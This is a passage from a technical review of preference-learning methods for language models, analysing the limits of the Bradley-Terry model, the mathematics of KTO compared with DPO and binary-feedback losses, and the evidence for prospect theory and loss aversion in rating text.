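Averaging over people can have the same effect. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), three people each rank three answers consistently, but two prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. The arithmetic is the same as for one person who switches between three rankings.

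Additivity can fail even when no raters disagree about the order. Suppose half of the raters follow Bradley-Terry with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. The other half choose at random, which is Bradley-Terry with equal scores.

| Comparison | Careful raters | Random raters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% |
| A over C | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% |

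Bradley-Terry would predict 83.3 per cent for A over C from the first two pooled figures. The actual figure is 74.1 per cent, because half the raters choose at random and so no pooled preference can exceed 75 per cent. Careless raters alone are enough to produce this result, which is close to the 70 per cent triangle.

More pairwise data may not reveal how raters differ. Raheja and Pochhi report that comparisons of two responses can't identify the mixture of preferences in a population, whereas rankings of at least three can. Suppose half of the population ranks the responses A-B-C and the other half C-B-A. If each person judges one pair, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would distinguish this population from a random one, because it always puts B in the middle, while a random population does so only a third of the time.

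### What the scores mean when the model is false

Fitting Bradley-Terry still produces an answer when the model is false. By Pukdee and colleagues' decomposition of the loss, unlimited data would lead to the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The choice of which pairs to compare therefore changes the scores, even if nobody's preferences change. For the 70 per cent triangle, with the remaining comparisons split equally between the other two pairs, the predictions are:

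| Share of comparisons between A and C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 81.2% |
| 33% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 71.1% |

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the website, treats its scores the same way. It defines them as the values that minimise the expected loss and calculates their uncertainty by a method that remains valid even if Bradley-Terry is false.

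When every pair is equally common, minimizing the loss makes the total number of wins the model predicts for each response equal its actual total. A response with a higher average win rate therefore always has a higher score. Ranking options by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024) that ordinary preference learning applies this rule when it pools people or circumstances that the data don't distinguish.

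The Borda count can rank a response above one that beats it. In an example from Xing, the true quality of A, B and C is 2, 1 and 0. The flaws in C are obvious next to B, but the other differences are hard to notice. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent of the time and B to C 88 per cent of the time. Most people prefer the better response in every pair, yet B has a higher average win rate than A, 64 per cent against 60 per cent. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first.

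Xing also proves that better statistics can't fix this, because choice probabilities alone don't separate quality from attention. A nearly even split might mean that two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious fault that few raters noticed. A developer would need other information to tell these apart, or a way to help raters see the fault.

Sun and colleagues argue that wrong probabilities are often harmless, since a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. This is true when a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The right order isn't enough for DPO, where the size of each score difference, divided by β, determines how far the policy shifts from one response to the other. Xing's example shows that the order can also be wrong.

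### Models without a single score

General preference models drop the assumption that each response has one score. The simplest version feeds both responses to a network and trains it to predict the choice, which allows any pattern of preferences but requires a separate calculation for every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce the cost by giving each response a vector instead of a score. With two numbers per response, (a, b), the log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 2 are

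a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

If b is 1 for every response, this is a₁ − a₂, the Bradley-Terry formula. If three responses instead have vectors of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart, each beats the next in a cycle. A length of about 0.89 gives the cycle with two-thirds majorities. With enough numbers per response, the vectors can represent any set of pairwise log-odds.

A cycle has no best response, so these methods also need a different objective. A common choice is a game between two policies, each maximising the chance that its response is preferred to the other's. At equilibrium, neither policy can improve its chance by changing. For the two-thirds cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. In Xing's example, the equilibrium policy always answers A, because A beats both alternatives.

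The change of objective matters here as much as the change of model. IPO doesn't assume Bradley-Terry either, but it maximises the average win rate against a fixed set of responses. If that set contains A, B and C equally often and the KL penalty is weak, IPO favours B, which also has the highest Bradley-Terry score.

Zhang and colleagues' model learned cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than chance. However, they constructed the cycles from ratings of different qualities rather than observing them in people's choices. Bakshi and colleagues tested a model of this type, along with other flexible models, on human votes from Chatbot Arena. On held-out votes, these models lowered the loss by at most 0.0002 per vote, from about 1.05, and they did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of chatbots that were not in the training data. A correction with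 six extra parameters, based on which chatbots were related, did better than any of the flexible models, mostly because it predicted ties more accurately.

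## What can be proved about KTO?

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer one proposition and two theorems to explain why KTO could match or beat DPO, even when trained on preference pairs split into single labels. Their revised paper changes the proofs and wording of the 2024 publication but keeps the claims. The mathematics is sound, but it explains less than they suggest. Minimising the loss directly is more informative. It shows that, with a fixed reference point, KTO learns which label is more common for a response but not how common it is.

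### Examples that score very high or very low

Let z be a response's implied reward minus the reference point. The response's gradient is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by a factor of size

λ_y β σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz))

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a response's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as z goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. With β = 0.1, a desirable response 50 nats below the reference point gets 2.7 per cent of the maximum weight. A 500-token response can fall that far if each token becomes about 10 per cent less probable. KTO may therefore never learn from such a response, even if its label is right. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

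This property comes from the logistic function and has little to do with prospect theory. On Kahneman and Tversky's power curve, which KTO replaced with the logistic function, the slope 50 nats from the reference point is still 63 per cent of the slope at 1 nat.

### Equal choices, unequal values

The first theorem states that two reward functions can give the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same optimal policy but different distributions of value, if the value function is logistic and the reference point is fixed. The proof adds a constant to every reward. Suppose β is 1, the reference point is 0, and two responses have rewards of 1 and −1. Their values are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 3 to both rewards changes the values to 0.98 and 0.88, but the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the first response stays at 88 per cent.

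The result requires a fixed reference point. If the reference point is an average reward, as in KTO's own definition, adding 3 to every reward also adds 3 to the reference point, and the values stay the same. KTO also couldn't represent both the original and the shifted rewards, because only one reward function in each equivalence class is the log-ratio of a real policy.

Ethayarajh and colleagues correctly conclude that, under their assumption, preference probabilities alone don't identify prospect-theoretic values. They add that this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO is larger with human judges than with an LLM judge. But the theorem doesn't show that KTO recovers the values. Their human judges also chose between two responses, and under Bradley-Terry, adding a constant to both rewards doesn't affect that choice.

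### Contradictory preferences

The second theorem concerns a prompt with two responses, a and b, where a share p of raters, more than half, prefers a. If the reference policy favours b strongly enough that

p^(1/β) π_ref(a|x) < (1 − p)^(1/β) π_ref(b|x)

then DPO's optimal policy gives more probability to b, the minority's choice. A KTO update with equal weights raises the probability of a relative to b. Ethayarajh and colleagues infer that KTO has better worst-case outcomes when feedback is contradictory.

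The comparison is uneven because it compares DPO's final optimum with the direction of KTO's update. Let u be the scaled implied reward of a minus that of b. The derivative of DPO's expected loss with respect to u is σ(u) − p. At the reference policy, u is zero and the derivative is ½ − p, which is negative, so gradient descent raises the majority's response, as KTO's update does. DPO stops when σ(u) = p, where the predicted log-odds match the data.

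The earlier example, in which 60 per cent of people prefer the short answer, meets the theorem's condition at β = 1. DPO raises the short answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.27. KTO also raises it. At the start, the derivative of the loss with respect to the short answer's log-odds is −0.05 for KTO, half of DPO's −0.1. But KTO's derivative stays negative for every policy that gives both answers some probability, so the short answer's probability keeps rising towards 1.

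Which endpoint is better depends on the developer's aim. On the RLHF objective with β = 1, a policy that always gives the short answer scores −1.20, well below the reference policy's 0.08. A developer who wants the majority's answer would prefer KTO's endpoint, although DPO with a lower β would come close to it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that wide use of such models could make people's preferences more uniform.

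### What the loss targets

Suppose the reference point is fixed, both weights are 1, and raters label a response desirable with frequency q. With u now standing for β(r − z₀), the loss is 1 − σ(u) for a desirable label and σ(u) for an undesirable one. The expected loss is

q(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − q)σ(u) = q + (1 − 2q)σ(u)

The expected loss keeps falling as the score u rises if q, the share of raters who like the response, is above one half, and as u drops if q is below one half. At exactly one half, the loss doesn't depend on u. Training therefore pushes the score up without limit whether 51 per cent of raters like a response or 99 per cent do, although at the same score the gradient is 49 times as large in the second case.

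The table compares KTO's loss with cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of the labels, for a response that 80 per cent of raters label desirable.

| Score u | σ(u) | KTO's expected loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.228 | 0.649 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.201 | 1.202 |

KTO's loss is the distance between σ(u) and the label. If 80% of the labels are 1, the average loss approaches its lower limit of 0.2 only as σ(u) approaches 1. Average cross-entropy is lowest when σ(u) equals the true frequency, 0.8. KTO's loss therefore isn't a proper loss.

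Statisticians studied this function, which they call the sigmoid loss, well before KTO. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, show that one can tell from its minimiser only whether q is above or below one half. They also prove that a model's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most twice the amount by which its sigmoid loss exceeds the minimum. A loss within 0.01 of the minimum therefore guarantees an error rate within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible. The bound of Wills and colleagues for DPO involves a square root, so it requires a loss within 0.0002 of the minimum for the same guarantee.

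Unequal weights move the threshold from one half to

λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

If λ_U is 2.25 and λ_D is 1, as the median student's loss aversion would suggest, KTO raises a response's probability only if more than 69 per cent of its labels are desirable. If the weights instead give desirable and undesirable labels equal total influence, the threshold is the share of desirable labels in the whole dataset. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, KTO then raises the probability of any response for which more than 9 per cent of the labels are desirable.

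Ethayarajh and colleagues also claim that KTO implicitly ignores intransitive data. This can be checked for labels that come from preference pairs, where q is a response's average win rate. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin and in equally many comparisons. Every response wins half the time, so KTO's expected push on each is zero. DPO leaves them unchanged too, because equal scores minimise its loss on such a cycle. The theorem on contradictory preferences doesn't distinguish the methods here, because it covers only two responses and a cycle needs at least three.

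In practice, most responses have only one label, so their observed q is 0 or 1 and cross-entropy also drives their scores to extremes. The difference in targets matters when a network treats similar responses alike, which in effect pools their labels.

### Tolerance of flipped labels

Suppose each label flips with probability ε, below one half, regardless of the response. The frequency of desirable labels changes from q to q′ = q + ε(1 − 2q), and therefore

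1 − 2q′ = (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2q)

Flipping 30 per cent of the labels at random lowers a response's approval rate from 80 to 62 per cent, but KTO still raises the response's probability.

This tolerance of flipped labels extends to networks that can't give every response its ideal score. The sigmoid loss is symmetric, meaning that its values at u and −u add up to a constant, here 1. If a policy's expected loss on the true labels is L, its expected loss when a random fraction ε of the labels is flipped is (1 − 2ε)L + ε. Flipping therefore doesn't change how the policies rank. It does shrink the average gradient, by 60 per cent in this example, so finding the best policy takes more data.

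Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, and its target for the same response falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The target is still positive, so a flexible enough network would raise the same responses, but less flexible models can fail badly. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that random label flips can reduce a linear model to guessing if it minimises any loss from a standard convex family, as van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) explain in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*.

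Robustness makes optimisation harder, because a symmetric loss that never goes below zero can't be convex, as *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) notes. KTO's loss is flat at both ends, so training can stall on a response with a badly wrong score. The only convex symmetric loss is a straight line with no lower limit, which KTO would have if its value function were linear. Robustness also has a social drawback, because flipped labels and real disagreement look the same in the data. Training that ignores mistakes therefore ignores a minority's sincere preferences too.

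One-sided mistakes are harder to handle. Suppose raters reject 40 per cent of the responses they should approve but never approve one they should reject. A response that deserves approval 80 per cent of the time then gets it only 48 per cent of the time. This is below the 50 per cent threshold that equal weights set, so KTO lowers the response's probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that a symmetric loss has the same minimiser on clean and corrupted labels if both labels have equal total weight. This holds for any two error rates, as long as the labels remain informative and the mistakes don't depend on the response. If half of all labels should have been desirable, the mistakes reduce that share to 30 per cent. Balancing the weights lowers the threshold to 30 per cent too, so KTO raises the response's probability, as it would with correct labels. This is a better argument for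 balancing KTO's weights than loss aversion.

Preference pairs don't need this correction. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that swapping the two responses in a pair reverses its label, which makes one-sided mistakes equivalent to symmetric ones. Its method, SymPO, applies a symmetric loss, such as the sigmoid loss, to DPO's difference in scores. The paper proves that, with enough data covering every pair, the resulting rewards rank the responses correctly, though their sizes are unreliable. A correct ranking is enough to give the policy a higher average true reward than the reference policy. This guarantee doesn't apply to KTO, whose target only separates responses above the threshold from those below it.

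With 40 per cent of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, SymPO with the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 60.7 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for DPO. SymPO also led by 63.3 to 60.3 per cent without added flips, so the flips account for only part of its lead. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real labelling mistakes depend on the responses, since raters confuse similar ones more often.

### When the reference point moves

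Because KTO treats the reference point as a constant when computing the gradient, the average push on a response's log-probability is proportional to (2q − 1)σ(u)σ(−u) at every step. The reference point affects the strength of the push through u, but the direction depends only on q.

A moving reference point does change how the loss behaves. In an appendix to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) work out a case with two outcomes, each with a reference probability of one half. If the model gives the desirable outcome a probability of p, its log-ratio exceeds the exact KL reference point by

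(1 − p) log [p / (1 − p)]

This gain is zero at p = 0.5 and peaks at 0.28 when p is about 0.78. It returns to zero as p approaches 1 because an outcome that the model always produces can't be better than the model's average. Beyond 0.78, a KTO step that makes the outcome more probable therefore increases its loss once the program updates the reference point. The probability can still go to 1, but the score no longer becomes extreme.

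Including the reference point in the gradient would change the updates. *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for a KTO objective for diffusion models, which adds a term for the change in the KL divergence. Such a term pulls the policy back towards the reference policy for desirable examples, whose value rises as the reference point falls, and pushes it away for undesirable examples, whose value rises with the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this term out to make training more stable.

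The analysis with a fixed reference point is sometimes close to what happens in practice. If the reference policy comes from SFT on the same responses that KTO treats as desirable, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the estimated reference point to fall quickly towards zero, and they suggest setting it to zero. Even then, the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to one. If raters approve of several responses, giving more probability to one leaves less for the others, and the formula for a single response doesn't determine how the probability is divided among them.

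### A derivation for binary feedback

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive a loss for single labels from DPO instead of prospect theory. They treat the language model as a classifier that predicts a thumbs-up with probability σ(r), where r is DPO's scaled implied reward, and train it with cross-entropy. For a desirable response with reward r_w and an undesirable one with reward r_l, the loss is

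−log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

They prove that this is always greater than the DPO loss on the same pair. The proof multiplies out two brackets:

(1 + e^(−r_w))(1 + e^(r_l)) = 1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l)) + e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l)

The logarithm of the left-hand side is the cross-entropy. The logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss, and the other two terms are positive. The cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the DPO loss, and reducing it lowers that bound. KTO's loss can't be an upper bound on the DPO loss, because with default weights it is at most 2 for a pair, while the DPO loss has no maximum.

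The cross-entropy upper bound can be far above the DPO loss if both rewards have drifted in the same direction. With rewards of 5 and 3, the DPO loss is 0.13 but the cross-entropy is 3.06. Subtracting the same number δ from both rewards can lower the cross-entropy without changing the DPO loss. Jung and colleagues prove that setting δ to the midpoint of the two rewards minimizes the extra terms in the cross-entropy. In this example, a δ of 4 shifts the rewards to 1 and −1 and reduces the cross-entropy to 0.63. Unpaired data have no such midpoints, so the method uses a single δ, halfway between the average rewards of desirable and undesirable examples.

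The proof also requires the desirable and undesirable examples to have the same mix of prompts. But if a model writes well and codes badly, its thumbs-up data will mostly concern writing and its thumbs-down data will mostly concern code. Jung and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on each undesirable example by the odds that its prompt belongs to the thumbs-up data, which a small classifier estimates from the prompt. Suppose users approve 80 per cent of answers about writing and 10 per cent of answers about code. An undesirable example then has a weight of 4 if it is about writing and one ninth if it is about code, which gives both labels equal total weight within each subject.

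The reweighting changes the best shifted reward for a response from the log-odds of a thumbs-up to those log-odds minus the log-odds for the prompt as a whole. If 20 per cent of users approve a coding answer and the usual rate is 10 per cent, the best shifted reward is therefore 0.81. With equal weights, KTO would push the same answer down. The correction assumes that, for each prompt, the good and bad responses behind the two datasets come from the same distribution.

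Jung and colleagues describe their method as implicitly minimising the DPO loss. This is too strong, because the method minimises an upper bound on that loss, which does not necessarily minimise the loss itself. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer response a to response b, and a developer splits these choices into single labels. Response a is then labelled desirable 80 per cent of the time and b 20 per cent of the time. The shifted rewards that minimise the bound are 1.39 for a and −1.39 for b. The gap of 2.77 implies that 94 per cent of people prefer a, whereas the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, which corresponds to the actual 80 per cent.

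The two losses agree if the labels are independent. Suppose users judge each response separately and approve it with probability σ(r − δ). When exactly one of two responses gets a thumbs-up, the probability that it is the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The losses differ when a preference pair is split into two labelled examples, because one response's label always determines the other's. Unlike KTO's loss, the unweighted cross-entropy is therefore the negative log-likelihood of an explicit model of judgement for real thumbs-up data.

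Most of the practical difference between cross-entropy and KTO comes from the logarithm in the cross-entropy loss. The logarithm makes the loss a proper scoring rule but removes the symmetry that protects KTO from flipped labels. For a desirable response with a score of −5, the cross-entropy gradient is about 150 times KTO's.

The reference points differ too, since δ, unlike KTO's estimate, can be negative. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, warn that averaging all the rewards in a batch together pulls δ towards the more common label. If desirable examples have an average reward of 2, undesirable ones have an average of −2, and there are nine undesirable examples for every desirable one, the pooled average is −1.6, although the midpoint is 0. They keep a separate running average for each label, which restores the midpoint.

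## Do people judge text in the way prospect theory describes?

The proofs about KTO depend only on its formula, so they hold however people judge text. Prospect theory is only a reason for choosing that formula. It is a good reason if the theory describes both how people choose between gambles and how they judge text. The evidence on gambles is extensive and mostly favourable, although researchers have long disputed loss aversion. There seems to be no direct evidence on text.

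### The original choices, repeated

Kahneman and Tversky based their 1979 theory on 20 choices between gambles, each answered by at most 141 people. In 2020, researchers put 17 of these choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The 1979 participants had clearly favoured one option in 16 of the 17 choices, and the new participants favoured the same option in 15 of those 16. But their preferences were usually weaker. When each choice was compared separately in each country, the effect was smaller than in 1979 in 77 per cent of cases.

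One of the patterns that reappeared is the reflection effect, which is people's tendency to avoid risk when the possible outcomes are gains and take risks when they are losses. A value function that is concave for gains and convex for losses produces this pattern, and KTO's logistic curve has that shape.

The 1979 choices didn't test loss aversion. In *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, Collins quotes the psychologist Eldad Yechiam, who points out that Kahneman and Tversky argued strongly for loss aversion in their 1979 paper without reporting an experiment to support it. The successful replication therefore supports the curve's shape on each side of the reference point, but not the claim that the curve is steeper for losses.

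*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of the theory's other parameters from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people. The average exponent was 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so sensitivity diminishes faster than the 1992 estimate of 0.88 implies. Doubling a gain multiplies its subjective value by about 1.6 instead of 1.8.

The estimated curve is also straighter when people work through a list of choices than when they face one choice at a time, which prospect theory doesn't explain. Imai and colleagues mention a rival explanation for the curve, that some of its apparent curvature comes from imprecise perception of numbers. If that is right, there is less reason to expect the same curve for text, because a rater reading an answer has no sum of money to misperceive.

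*Behind the Paper*, a commentary on the 2020 replication, objects that prospect theory doesn't account for differences between individuals. It is right that an average pattern can replicate even when many people don't fit it. KTO uses one curve for all raters, so it has the same limitation.

### How general is loss aversion?

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of the loss-aversion coefficient λ. It covers 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. This is a little below Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 but clearly above 1.

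Earlier surveys of narrower sets of studies found less loss aversion. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, the 2021 working-paper version by Brown, Imai and colleagues, cites an average λ of 1.31 from a reanalysis of 17 articles on gambles that mixed gains and losses, and figures of 1.49 and 1.73 for shoppers' choices between brands. Averages of λ also run high because λ is a ratio. If one person gives losses twice the weight of gains (λ = 2) and another does the opposite (λ = 0.5), their average is 1.25, even though their biases are equal and opposite.

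*The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Gal and Rucker, 2017) reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses don't, on balance, affect people more than gains. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) replied with data from 17,720 people. Critics had objected that experiments relied on students, for whom the sums at stake were large, so the new samples included more than 3,000 millionaires and some of the bets were for only a few euros. People at every level of knowledge and experience were loss-averse on average, though those who knew more about a subject were less so.

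Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, traced this result to the design of the bets. Mrkva and colleagues had offered coin tosses to win €6 or lose between €2 and €7, and listed the losses in rising order. Most of the losses were smaller than the gain, so a person who dislikes extremes, or answers carelessly, can look loss-averse. When Zeif and Yechiam used the same amounts, only 23 per cent of people accepted the even bet, to win or lose 6. When they offered losses from $4 to $8, spread evenly around the gain and in random order, 51 per cent accepted the even bet.

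Across five experiments of this kind with 2,001 people, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small sums. The average λ was 1.16 for losses of about $40 and 1.54 for $100. Yechiam and Zeif also reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues and found a λ of only 1.07 for bets with equal gains and losses in no particular order, according to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models.

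Both sides therefore have large samples, and they disagree mainly about which bets measure loss aversion fairly. Zeif and Yechiam's evidence on small sums is persuasive because loss aversion disappeared when they changed the surrounding bets. They also found some loss aversion at higher stakes, so it isn't purely an artefact. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is usually a low-stakes judgement, and on this evidence even people judging money would show little loss aversion at such low stakes. KTO's default of equal weights is closer to that result than a λ of 2.25, although Ethayarajh and colleagues don't defend the default on these grounds.

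### Evidence from people who read text

Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the one for text. They leave open which value functions and reference points would describe how people judge language, and how much these vary from person to person and subject to subject. Liu and colleagues, who extended KTO in 2025, note that other researchers have confirmed prospect theory in areas other than money, but acknowledge that "there is no guarantee that it naturally extends to the generative modeling setting". They accept this limitation because their main aim is to train better models.

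Neither paper measures a value function for text. There does not seem to be a published study that measures one for people rating chatbot answers, although research on product reviews or search engines may contain something close. Most of the literature is about money, which was the reward in 154 of the 185 studies in Brown and colleagues' working paper. The rest involved rewards such as consumer goods, health and food.

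The closest evidence on value comes from *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), in which 117 people rated responses from four unnamed language models and bid money for access to them. People could tell the responses apart and had consistent tastes in style, but those who found a response more attractive didn't bid significantly more for it. Karim suggests that users treat good style as a baseline expectation. This would fit a reference point, since people give little credit for what they already expect. But the experiment didn't vary what people expected, and the sample was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

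Weak evidence also suggests that the reference point moves. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who, when scoring texts for subjectivity, felt inclined to give lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Other researchers have reported order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. We would expect this if people compare a text with those they have just read, as Ethayarajh and colleagues suppose. However, the annotator's report is one person's impression, and it concerns subjectivity rather than quality. The annotator may also have used the scale differently without perceiving the texts differently.

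Some researchers model readers without a reference point, which is a plausible alternative to starting from prospect theory. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) treats a reader's evaluation of a story as a sum of contributions from features of its style, structure and content. It assumes this form and doesn't test it against prospect theory, so it isn't evidence against a reference point.

More basically, raters may have no stable values to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters may construct a preference when asked for one, especially on ambiguous questions. It cites experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating. If the same happens with text, splitting preference pairs into single labels would produce different data from asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each response. The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't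 measure how often this happens.

Raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in only 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. A person who picks their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, would agree with themselves this often. With judgements this noisy, measuring how much a curve bends would take many of them.

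### Dollars and nats

In a gamble, the participant and the researcher both know the size of every outcome, so they can ask whether losing $100 matters more than gaining $100. Text has no comparable unit for how much better or worse an edit makes an answer. If raters react more strongly to an edit that spoils an answer than to one that improves it, they may be loss-averse, or the first edit may have been a bigger change. For the same reason, a finding that bad answers lower a chatbot's rating more than good ones raise it wouldn't establish loss aversion.

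KTO measures outcomes in nats, which a rater never sees. The choice of unit affects the curve's shape as well as its scale. If training has multiplied a response's probability by R, its outcome in nats is z = log R. A power curve with the exponent from 1992, R^0.88, is concave in R, but the same curve written in nats is e^(0.88z), which is convex. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not require human-aware losses to be concave for gains, partly because the implied reward is already a logarithm.

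Nats have one link to people's judgements, through the identity in DPO's derivation. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 10 nats between two responses under the optimal policy, at β = 0.1, means 73 per cent of them prefer the first response. Researchers could check this by asking people to choose between the two. But the link depends on DPO's model of choice and holds only once training has reached the optimum.

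Replacing money with a Bradley-Terry reward also changes what the value function does. The reward already summarises how people react, so KTO would be adding a further curve to a measure of human judgement. The 1992 experiments don't show how strong that further curve should be.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

Testing the value function is easier than measuring how people perceive the probabilities of all possible texts, because it takes only a few carefully made answers. Researchers could avoid the problem of units by keeping the answers the same and changing only what raters expect.

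Suppose every question asks for ten facts, and all the answers have the same length and style, with any mistakes marked. Three groups of raters first read 20 answers from an assistant that makes eight mistakes per answer for one group, four for another and none for the last. Everyone then chooses which of two new assistants will answer the next question. The steady one always makes four mistakes, while the variable one is equally likely to make none or eight.

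The table shows each outcome as a gain or loss in correct facts relative to what the group is used to. The last two columns give the steady assistant's value minus the variable one's average value. The money curve uses the 1992 medians, and one mistake equals 0.5 on the scaled axis of KTO's curve.

| Usual mistakes | Steady assistant | Variable assistant | Steady assistant's lead, money curve | Steady assistant's lead, KTO's default curve |
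|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +4 | +8 or 0 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0 | +4 or −4 | 2.12 | 0 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 or −8 | −0.61 | −0.14 |

The two columns have different units, so only the pattern within each column matters. On the money curve, the steady assistant should be most popular in the middle group, where loss aversion makes the variable assistant unattractive. On KTO's default curve, the steady assistant's popularity should fall from the first group to the last, with an even split in the middle group. Changing the scale of KTO's curve would change the size of each lead but not which assistant is ahead.

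If all three groups chose alike, that would count against both models. The groups would choose alike if each answer had a fixed value to the rater, however that value depended on the number of mistakes. A clear preference for the steady assistant in the last group would also count against both models, because both curves predict that people gamble when every outcome is a loss or no change.

Zeif and Yechiam's results suggest some precautions. Neither assistant should be the default, and raters who make several choices should see those choices in random order. Pay shouldn't depend on the number of mistakes, or the experiment would measure attitudes to money again. The researchers should ask raters how many mistakes they expect, since a null result would mean little if the first 20 answers didn't change their expectations. Detecting a difference between 50 per cent in one group and 60 per cent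 in the other would take nearly 400 people per group if each made one choice.

A second part could test the reference point that KTO uses. Raters would give the same four-mistake answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after reading good or bad answers to either the same question or unrelated ones. If only answers to the same question changed the ratings, the psychological argument for KTO's batch estimate would fail.

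Comparing single ratings with side-by-side ones would also be worthwhile. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offers a template. It uses language models as simulated participants, who rate outcomes singly, jointly or with a memory condition, and it fits separate curves for gains and losses in each case. Its results can't stand in for people's ratings. A study with human raters could also include experts on the subject of the questions. If the findings of Mrkva and colleagues about car buyers extend to text, the experts should be less loss-averse than the other raters.

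Even a clear result in favour of prospect theory would describe value as a function of mistakes, which KTO doesn't use as an input. To test KTO's curve, which is measured in nats, researchers would have to compute the log-ratio of every rated answer under several trained models and compare these values with the ratings.

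## Does KTO fit human preferences as well as DPO?

KTO could teach a model to write what people like even if prospect theory is wrong about text, so the direct test is to compare the trained models. People favoured KTO in what seems to be the only published study where they rated answers from both methods. LLM judges have been less consistent, and in other researchers' tests they have mostly favoured DPO. KTO has the better record on school mathematics problems, but those don't measure what people prefer.

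### Human judges

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained one version of Mistral-7B with DPO and another with KTO, both on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations between users and an assistant. They sampled 256 test prompts, each a conversation ending with a user's message. Workers at an annotation company saw a model's reply beside the dataset's reference reply and picked the more appropriate one. Skipping questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, left 214 comparisons for each method. GPT-4 also judged the two models against reference replies.

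| Judge | KTO's win rate | DPO's win rate | KTO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 | 10.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 | 5.2 points |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals. With human judges, KTO won 23 more comparisons than DPO, a difference significant at the 5 per cent level. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of comparisons as independent puts the true lead between 2 and 20 points. The study is therefore decent evidence that KTO's model was better, but only weak evidence of the size of its lead.

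The difference in GPT-4's judgements isn't significant. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO's lead is even bigger with people than with an LLM judge, but that difference isn't significant either. The lead is 5.6 points larger with people, and by the same rough calculation the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 16. GPT-4's narrower intervals also imply that it judged more than twice as many replies as people did, so the two comparisons didn't use the same set of questions.

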